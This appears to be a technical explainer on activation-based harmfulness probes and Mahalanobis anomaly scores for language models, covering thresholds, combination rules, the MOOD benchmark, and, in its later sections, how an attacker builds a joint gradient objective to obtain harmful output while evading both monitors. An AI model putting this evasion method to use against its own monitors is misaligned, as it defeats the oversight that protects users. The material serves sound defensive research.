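# Joint Attack Objectives Against Harmfulness Probes and Activation Anomaly Scores

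## What do a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly score measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. That training often fails, so many developers add monitors that check each conversation and flag problems. Some monitors are separate language models that read the text. Others read the activations of the model they protect, which are the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute.

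Activation monitors come in two main kinds. A harmfulness probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to tell harmful requests or answers from harmless ones. An activation anomaly score measures how far an activation lies from those that ordinary inputs produce, and uses no harmful examples. An attacker who faces both must obtain a harmful answer while keeping both scores low, and can combine these goals into a joint objective, a single quantity to minimise.

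### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, and every layer adds to it the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and of a small neural network that works on each token separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, each activation has 896 numbers. The model has 24 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 240 activations, and people who build detectors have to choose which to use. Many choose the last token of the prompt, because only its activations can include information from the whole prompt.

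*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used simple classifiers to find out what information a frozen network's internal states contain. Later researchers used these classifiers as safety monitors.

The simplest probe is linear. For an activation h it computes

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so s(h) measures how far h lies along the direction w. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples come out near 1 and harmless ones near 0. In use, the probe raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

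Larger probes keep this last step but change its input. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which has about 350,000 parameters. The probe first combines the activations of successive tokens in a small recurrent network, then applies a weighted sum and a logistic function of the same form.

A harmfulness probe is connected to harm only through the labels on its training examples. Training finds a direction that separates the two labeled groups, and that direction can reflect any consistent difference between them.

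### The Mahalanobis distance

An anomaly score starts from harmless inputs alone. The defender runs a collection of ordinary prompts through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and computes two summaries. The mean μ is the average activation. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation is then

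M²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

h − μ is the displacement from the average. Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales that displacement by the spread of the harmless activations, so a short displacement in a direction where they hardly vary can add more to the score than a long one in a direction where they vary widely.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and the defender has to simplify it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps only the diagonal, which ignores how coordinates vary together. This discards useful information, since *Trust The Typical* (2026) credits the covariance of safe text for a much cleaner separation between safe and toxic text. The distance is an old and well-tested tool for spotting unusual inputs. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites MAAD, a benchmark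 of misaligned model behaviour, in which the distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that four harmless prompts produced (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). Their mean is μ = (4, 4). Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between them is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. So Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 off it. Its determinant is 25 − 16 = 9, and its inverse has 5/9 on the diagonal and −4/9 off it. For a displacement (d₁, d₂) the formula becomes

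M² = (5d₁² − 8d₁d₂ + 5d₂²)/9

Two new activations, A = (8, 8) and B = (8, 0), both lie 5.66 from the mean in ordinary distance. A's displacement is (4, 4), so M² = (80 − 128 + 80)/9 = 3.6. B's displacement is (4, −4), so M² = (80 + 128 + 80)/9 = 32. B's M² is larger because the harmless activations stretch along the diagonal that passes through A, and B lies off that diagonal.

Add a probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −15, so that s(h) = h₁ + h₂ − 15.

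| Activation | Probe score s | After the logistic function | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (7, 7) | −1 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Harmless (1, 1) | −13 | below 0.001 | 2 |
| Harmless (5, 3) and (3, 5) | −7 | 0.001 | 2 |
| A = (8, 8) | 1 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| B = (8, 0) | −7 | 0.001 | 32 |

If the defender sets the probe's threshold at 0.5 and the anomaly threshold at M² = 9, the probe flags only A and the anomaly score flags only B. The probe measures position along one direction and is blind to movement at right angles to it. The anomaly score takes in every direction but attaches no meaning to any of them, so a harmless prompt in a strange format can score high, and a dangerous request in everyday wording can score low. (In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors*, a test of combined detectors, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), adding two anomaly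 scores to a trained guard model raised average recall by 7 percentage points.)

### Thresholds, false positives and recall

Defenders usually set a threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) scored 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1%. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags at that threshold. Lowering the threshold can only raise both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

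Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all harmless traffic, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful inputs at a low false positive rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), ShieldGemma, a text classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

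Setting a threshold also requires enough harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent examples for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. By the same arithmetic, a 1% limit requires 299 examples.

The examples must also resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At the same thresholds, it flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, 5.73% of harmless security questions from a test of excessive refusal, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source.

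### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for attacks on detectors that protect image classifiers. The same levels apply to language models.

- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. In the example above, that means w, b, μ and Σ, and in the worst case both thresholds.
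- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Such an attacker can build a substitute from similar data and hope that whatever passes the substitute also passes the original.
- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the model alone.

Other papers use these terms differently. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls the levels white-box, grey-box and black-box. Its zero-knowledge attacker may still query the system and see its labels or confidence scores, which is a considerable advantage over an attacker who does not suspect a detector.

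*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that evaluations often assume an attacker who knows at least the learning algorithm and the features it uses, because relying on keeping the method secret is security through obscurity. This assumption is even more justified for a model with public weights, since anyone can compute its activations and only the detector's own parameters can stay private.

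### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

Probes are close to perfect on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activation of the last prompt token in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy on such test prompts always exceeded 98%. They then trained classifiers on one harmful dataset and tested them on others. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests absent from training.

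Three further experiments pointed to the cause, which was that the probes had learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. First, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. Second, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request and keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When the same model paraphrased them to remove the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Third, the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The information about harm was available, since three of the models classified at least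 96.5% of the prompts correctly when asked directly.

The sharp drop in accuracy on new datasets probably overstates the problem somewhat. Accuracy was measured at the classifier's built-in threshold, so a low score can reflect a misplaced threshold, a poor ranking of prompts, or both. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench in twelve small models and found that the directions still ranked HarmBench prompts above ordinary ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

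Rewording a harmful request can change whether a probe flags it. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and gave them to Gemma-4-31B. At a 1% false positive rate, a linear probe on the model's activations flagged 43% of the indirect versions, 79% of the direct ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Its AUROC on the indirect versions was still 0.91. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. The probe flagged 21% of the indirect versions that the model answered and 67% of those that the model refused.

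More and better training data improves probes considerably. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on over a million labelled pieces of conversation about cyber security. At their 5% setting, it detected 93.1% of harmful pieces in held-out sessions, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. However, the held-out sessions came from the same sources as the training data, and the probe's recall was lower, at 78.7%, on an outside set of short harmful requests.

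### Comparison with the model's own refusals

A monitor is most useful if it catches harmful requests that the model itself lets through. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) tested whether monitors do this, using 38 activation readers on 15 open models. It used 2,248 prompts reworded to look like the wrong class. The 1,712 harmful ones used slang or gave a respectable justification, and the 536 harmless ones used violent words or jailbreak-style wrapping.

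They treated each model's refusals as a detector. For each model, they set every reader's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each caught. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. They read activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token before the reply. The reader Latent Guard scores a prompt by whether its activations point more towards the average harmful example or the average harmless one.

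| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% |
| Text classifier on the probe's training examples | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

Only the last row shows an activation reader clearly ahead, and Mishra and colleagues argue that at this position it mostly reads the model's decision to refuse. They tested this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends on the prompt alone cannot predict both outcomes, and their statistic equals 0 for such a score. Latent Guard reached 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply, while the model's own probability of opening with a refusal reached 0.49. A monitor that reads the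 refusal decision tends to fail when the model fails to refuse, which limits its value as a second check.

The refusal figures are rough because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase. In a sample of 135 replies without such a phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. The results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. With the threshold set only on harmless prompts with violent words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction beat the refusals by 47 percentage points, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wrapping.

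### An anomaly score from harmless prompts alone

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) introduces LatentBiopsy, which needs only 200 harmless prompts. It takes the last-token activation of each prompt and finds the direction c along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt, it computes the angle θ between the prompt's last-token activation and c. The resulting score ranks prompts by (θ − μ₀)²/σ₀², where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the angles for the harmless prompts. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance in one dimension.

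Llorente-Saguer tested it on six variants of two Qwen models with under a billion parameters each, using 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. It separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964, and from harmless prompts with aggressive wording with an AUROC of 1.000. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mean angle was 1.18 radians for harmless prompts (standard deviation 0.27) and 1.80 for harmful ones, about 2.3 standard deviations away. In the other model family, the harmful prompts lay on the opposite side of the mean, which the squared score handles without adjustment. Detection worked about as well on the two variants whose weights had been edited to remove their ability to refuse.

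These numbers are weak evidence of how well the score detects harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the evaluation prompts, and all the harmful prompts came from one dataset with a narrow style. A month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reported that every AdvBench prompt in its sample ended in a punctuation mark and almost none of the ordinary prompts did, so final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. When Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and pooled activations over all tokens instead of using only the last one, the same kind of angle score had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77 on twelve models and caught at most 1.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the punctuation. Under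 the same conditions, a direction fitted with 100 labelled examples of each class caught 80% of harmful prompts.

Other anomaly scores do better on some models. On plain harmful requests, the AUROC of the diagonal Mahalanobis score in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* was 0.34 lower than a supervised detector's on Llama-3, but only 0.04 lower on the larger Qwen-14B.

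## Why would a defender use both detectors?

A classifier learns a boundary between two labelled groups, so it assigns even an input unlike either group to one of them. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. An anomaly score fitted to the same pictures should be high for the aeroplane, but it would be useless for telling cats from dogs.

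A defender who uses both hopes that each will catch what the other misses. The trained classifier covers familiar kinds of harm, including harm in everyday wording, and the anomaly score covers inputs unlike anything in the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) builds this division of labour into the score itself. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe example and to the average unsafe one, and keeps the smaller of the two. Familiar harm therefore scores low and is the classifier's job. (This version does need harmful examples.)

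### The MOOD benchmark

Detectors are hard to test on unforeseen failures because commercial safety classifiers were trained on most of the known ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own detectors on a restricted set of data. They published their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in May 2026.

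The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chat prompts. One language model wrote replies at various levels of harm and another judged how harmful they were. The set leaves out seven kinds of failure, each of which has its own test set:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training (583 conversations)
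- pretending that a failed or nonexistent software tool worked (1,458)
- secretly using a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone (1,488)
- writing insecure code (1,998)
- scheming, in which the model's visible reasoning describes a hidden harmful goal (1,006)
- extreme flattery (2,203)
- subtly steering users into harming themselves (1,499)

Feng and colleagues checked for leaks by having a language model search a sample of the training conversations for each kind of failure. The model found matches in under 3% of the conversations for six kinds of failure and in 7.8% for the seventh, and most of these matches were the model's errors.

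The supervised detector in MOOD is a guard model, a whole language model fine-tuned to classify conversations, and is much larger than a harmfulness probe. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-token activation from those of safe training conversations. Both scores therefore come from the guard, not from the model that wrote the replies. Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum of the two scores and set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar harmless conversations, or about 22.

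The table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The middle column uses the highest score from five guards trained in the same way.

| Test set | One guard | Five guards | Guard and Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| Pretended tool success | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
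| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Steering users into harm | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 29.5% | 38.1% |

The published averages of 38.8% and 44.8% include familiar harm. The public *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* leaves it out, which gives a better measure of performance on unforeseen failures.

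Adding the anomaly score raised recall on every test set, and it raised average recall for all six base models that Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement in the table comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Together, the two detectors still missed over 90% of the conversations in both tool sets and in the insecure code set.

The size of the gain depends on choices a defender would have to make in advance. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the anomaly score added only 1.2 points to average recall, and at 2% it added 12.2. When Feng and colleagues used the original Gemma model's activations instead of the guard's to compute the distance, average recall was 39.4%, barely above the guard alone. They compared these versions on the test sets, so the 44.8% is probably somewhat optimistic.

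### Where the extra recall comes from

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard, built on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The anomaly score produced the largest relative gains on the test sets furthest from this line, such as insecure code and the two tool sets. Activation B in the two-dimensional example was a similar case. The gains on these sets are large only in relative terms, because the guard alone caught almost nothing there.

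Some unfamiliar conversations lay close to the line, which limits what any distance measure can detect. A guard learns to represent the differences that matter for its training labels and can discard others. *Position* criticises anomaly scores built on a classifier's features for a similar reason. Feng and colleagues also think their guard's activations had lost some distinctions, but those activations still worked better than the original model's.

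The five guards' scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same conversations and did not help. A second detector is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found the same with a real probe, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. Combining a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and the probe and classifier had less correlated scores than the two classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

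These two papers combine supervised detectors, and MOOD combines an anomaly score with a guard model. None of the three evaluates a harmfulness probe together with an anomaly score. An anomaly score may help a probe more than a guard model, because Wang and colleagues found that light probes can fail badly on unfamiliar harmful prompts. But it helps only if it flags those prompts, and it may not. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that its activation anomaly scores did not reliably detect clearly odd behavior in language models. Two scores more elaborate than the Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as it did.

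More varied training data is an alternative to the anomaly score, and in MOOD it did better on average. Feng and colleagues also trained guards on six of the seven held-out failures and tested each guard on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the seventh was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard and its anomaly score. Recall on scheming was 82%. Part of the improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since a guard trained on one kind of tool deception detects the other more easily. This training also requires the defender to anticipate six kinds of failure and collect examples of each, whereas the anomaly score needs only safe conversations.

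### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs

Harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The guard alone flagged none of them. The guard and the Mahalanobis score together flagged 98.4%, although their combined threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations.

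Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis score cut this to 7.6%, and average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. The distance formula helps explain why so few were enough. If k of the n examples used to fit the covariance lie at the same displacement from the mean, they add variance in that direction, and the squared distance of a new input at that displacement cannot exceed roughly n/k. At most 85,164 conversations went into the fit, so 20 examples limit the distance to about √(85,164/20) = 65, which is within the typical range of 50 to 100 in MOOD. Real Swahili conversations share only part of their displacement, so the limit is looser for them.

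The repair works only after someone notices the false alarms and confirms that the inputs are harmless. It also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more ordinary. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall does not measure how many the repaired detector would miss.

### Three ways to combine two scores

A defender with two detectors can flag an input if either one flags it, only if both do, or if a weighted sum of their scores exceeds a threshold. Suppose that each detector flags 1% of harmless inputs and that their false alarms are independent. Then the first two rules have these false positive rates:

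either: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

both: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

Suppose each detector flags 100 out of 10,000 harmless prompts, and their false alarms are independent. The "either" rule would then flag 199 of those prompts, and the "both" rule would flag 1. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the defender would have to tighten each detector to about 0.5% under "either", but could loosen each to 10% under "both". In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, especially when both detectors read the same activations. If the two detectors always flagged the same 100 harmless prompts, each rule would give a false-alarm rate of 1%.

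Flagging an input when either detector fires raises recall above that of each detector alone, while requiring both to fire lowers it. If the detectors independently catch 60% and 30% of harmful inputs, the first rule catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% and the second catches 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

Adding a weak detector can increase the total number of errors. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, considers two independent identity checks, one with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 1 in 100 and the other with rates of 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors, the stronger check alone makes 200 errors. Requiring people to pass both checks, which corresponds to flagging a prompt if either detector flags it, produces 1,099 false rejections and 1 false acceptance. That is 5.5 times as many errors, nearly all of them false alarms. A defender who fears missed attacks far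 more than false alarms might accept this. Otherwise, the weaker detector needs a stricter threshold.

A weighted sum uses how high each score is, which the other two rules ignore. NIST, the US standards institute, compared eight ways of combining scores from face and fingerprint recognition and found a well-chosen weighted sum nearly as good as the best methods. MOOD uses

S = S_guard + λ S_anomaly

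where λ is the weight on the anomaly score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate. They avoided tuning it on the held-out failures, since a defender would not have examples of those.

The two-dimensional example shows how the rules differ. The thresholds are still s = 0 for the probe and M² = 9 for the anomaly score. The weighted sum is s + 0.5M², with a threshold of 0.5 that none of the four harmless activations exceeds.

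| Activation | s | M² | Either | Both | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 8) | 1 | 3.6 | flag | pass | 2.8, flag |
| B = (8, 0) | −7 | 32 | flag | pass | 9, flag |
| C = (4, −2) | −13 | 20 | flag | pass | −3, pass |
| D = (8, 6) | −1 | 4 | pass | pass | 1, flag |
| E = (12, 4) | 1 | 35.6 | flag | flag | 18.8, flag |

The weighted sum catches D, which is slightly suspicious on both scores but below both thresholds. It misses C, whose very low probe score offsets a high anomaly score. An attacker can exploit this by reducing whichever score is easier to lower and leaving the other high.

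The "both" rule is the easiest of the three to exploit. An input passes unless both detectors flag it, so an attacker only has to avoid the easier one. At fixed thresholds, the pair's recall cannot exceed that of the weaker detector. Loosening the thresholds makes each detector harder to avoid, but the attacker still has to avoid only one. Under the "either" rule, the attacker must keep both scores low on the same input.

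Some systems partly require both detectors to flag an exchange, which reduces computation. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The classifier never sees the other exchanges, so an attacker only needs to evade the probe. The probe's low threshold makes that harder, since the probe passes on about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

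### Attackers in the MOOD tests

Feng and colleagues describe no test inputs optimised against their detectors. The jailbreaks come from an earlier collection and from the methods in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Some of these methods search automatically for prompts that the answering model will obey, but not for prompts that MOOD's detectors will miss. The other six test sets contain examples of a model behaving badly, with no attacker trying to hide it. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, MOOD tests zero-knowledge attackers at most.

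The guard and anomaly score together missed 35.3% of the jailbreaks. An attacker who knew about the detectors could do at least as well by reusing the jailbreaks that passed, and could probably do much better by searching for prompts that lower both scores. MOOD does not estimate how often such a search would produce jailbreaks that evade both detectors, which only an adaptive attack could measure.

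The improvement on jailbreaks may also shrink the most against such an attacker. Many of MOOD's jailbreaks look strange, with requests written in a simple cipher or surrounded by irrelevant text. This helps them get past the model's refusals, and people who did not expect an anomaly score had no reason to avoid looking strange.

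## What does a joint attack objective have to express?

An adaptive attack on two detectors starts from a definition of success. Suppose the defender flags an input when either detector fires. For an input x that produces the activation h, three conditions must then hold together:

1. the model complies, which means that it produces the behaviour the attacker wants
2. the probe score s(h) is no higher than the probe's threshold
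3. the anomaly score M²(h) is no higher than its own threshold

The inputs that meet all three conditions make up the feasible region, and the joint success rate is the share of attempts that end inside it. This rate cannot be calculated from the separate success rates for the three conditions. If 90% of attempts obtain the behaviour, 90% pass the probe and 90% pass the anomaly score, the joint success rate can range from 70%, if no attempt fails more than one condition, to 90%, if the same attempts fail all three.

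### From three conditions to one sum

Attackers usually search by gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that lowers some quantity fastest. A yes-or-no condition offers no such direction, because almost any small change leaves the answer as it was. The attacker therefore replaces each condition with a number that falls as the input gets closer to meeting it, and adds the numbers up:

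L = L_behaviour + α·L_probe + β·L_anomaly

The weights α and β set how much each detector term counts.

Carlini and Wagner carried out this replacement for image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They wanted the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label t. They rewrote "the classifier outputs t" as f ≤ 0, tried seven versions of f, and minimised the size of the change plus a constant times f. The version that worked best uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before it converts them to probabilities:

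f = max(highest logit of any other label − logit of t, 0)

If t has a logit of 3 and its strongest rival has 5, f is 2. Once t draws level, f is 0.

With a classifier alone, an attacker can avoid the sum by fixing a maximum change to the image and minimising f within that limit. The limit has a simple shape, so it is easy to bring the image back inside after each step. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains that a detector removes this option, because two conditions now depend on neural networks and only one of them can become the quantity to minimise. Attackers went back to a weighted sum, even though neural networks are not convex and the method is guaranteed to work only for convex functions.

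As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose an attacker can reach only three inputs and succeeds only if both losses are at most 7.

| Input | Behaviour loss | Detector loss | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | no |
| Y | 10 | 0 | no |
| Z | 6 | 6 | yes |

With a weight λ on the detector loss, the totals are 10λ for X, 10 for Y and 6 + 6λ for Z. Z, the only successful input, has a lower total than X only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than Y only if λ is below 0.67. No λ meets both conditions, so no weight makes Z the minimum.

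A joint attack that works well at one weight can do much worse at another. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) attacked four image classifiers protected by a detector that combines three signals. They counted an attempt as successful if the classifier mislabelled the image and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, did not flag it. When they varied only the weight, the joint success rate was between 86% and 99% at the best weight for each classifier, and between 15% and 24% at the largest weight they tried.

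### How the two detector terms pull

A linear probe computes s(h) = w·h + b, so the gradient of s with respect to h is w everywhere. Each step to lower the score therefore pushes h along −w, with the same strength whether the score is far above the threshold or just below it.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes this pattern in attacks on a linear detector that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. The attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the detector.

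If the attacker uses the probe's probability σ(s) instead of s, the gradient becomes σ(s)(1 − σ(s))·w. Its direction is still that of w, but the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to 0.045 at s = 3 and 0.0009 at s = 7. The gradient is therefore almost zero for an input that the probe flags with high confidence, and the search may stall at the start. Carlini and Wagner stress for a similar reason that their classifier loss uses logits rather than probabilities.

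For the anomaly score, write d = h − μ, so that M² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d. A small change e in the activation changes M² by

(d + e)ᵀΣ⁻¹(d + e) − dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 2eᵀΣ⁻¹d + eᵀΣ⁻¹e

The last term is negligible when e is small, so the gradient is 2Σ⁻¹(h − μ). It is zero at the mean and doubles when the displacement h − μ doubles.

The earlier two-dimensional case, with its mean at (4, 4), gives these gradients:

| Activation | Displacement from the mean | Gradient of M² | Length of gradient |
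|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 8) | (4, 4) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.3 |
| B = (8, 0) | (4, −4) | (8, −8) | 11.3 |
| E = (12, 4) | (8, 0) | (8.9, −7.1) | 11.4 |

A and B are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the pull on B is nine times as strong. The mean lies directly to the left of E, but descent moves E up as well as left, towards the diagonal along which the harmless activations spread.

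These gradients concern the activation, and an attacker can change only the input. The chain rule translates one into the other: if J is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the input, the probe's pull on the input is Jᵀw. J changes from input to input, so a constant pull on the activation becomes a varying pull on the pixels. (A prompt consists of separate tokens and cannot change by tiny amounts, so a search over text has to work differently, although the objective can have the same form.)

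A search that follows all three terms comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

∇L_behaviour + α·w + 2β·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) = 0

This equation includes neither threshold. If the detector terms are the raw scores, the resting point depends on the weights and may lie on either side of each threshold.

### Terms that stop at the threshold

An attacker can build the thresholds in by cutting each term off at zero. With thresholds τ_p for the probe and τ_a for the anomaly score:

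L_probe = max(s(h) − τ_p, 0)

L_anomaly = max(M²(h) − τ_a, 0)

Above its threshold, each term has the same gradient as before. Below it, the term is constant, so the search can use its remaining changes to meet the other conditions. If L_behaviour has the same form, the total is zero exactly when all three conditions hold, for any positive weights. For X, Y and Z, subtracting 7 from each loss and cutting off at zero gives totals of 3λ, 3 and 0, so Z is now the minimum for any positive λ. In a real network, gradient descent may still fail to find a point that meets every condition.

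An objective that includes a detector's raw score keeps rewarding lower scores after the input has passed. Recent results on image classifiers show how far this can go. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked several detectors one at a time, each together with the classifier it protected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 98% of the successfully mislabelled images passed a logistic classifier trained on activations, and 100% passed a Mahalanobis score with a diagonal covariance matrix. (A separate network trained against such attacks let 57% through.) The AUROC was 0.03 for the logistic classifier and 0.006 for the Mahalanobis score, which means that attacked images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. An attack that stopped at a 5% false positive threshold would have left its images scoring higher than about 95% of clean images. Pushing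 scores well below the threshold evidently did little to hinder these attacks. But each attack had only one detector to pass, so these figures do not give a joint success rate against both.

An attacker has good reason to overshoot the threshold a little. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can shift the threshold slightly to stop an attack that only just crosses it. Also, an attacker who works from a substitute detector can only estimate where the threshold is.

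Carlini and Wagner's attack on a density detector left such a margin. The detector compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that had the same label, and flagged the image if few were close. The attack's penalty was

max(−log(density) − ε, 0)

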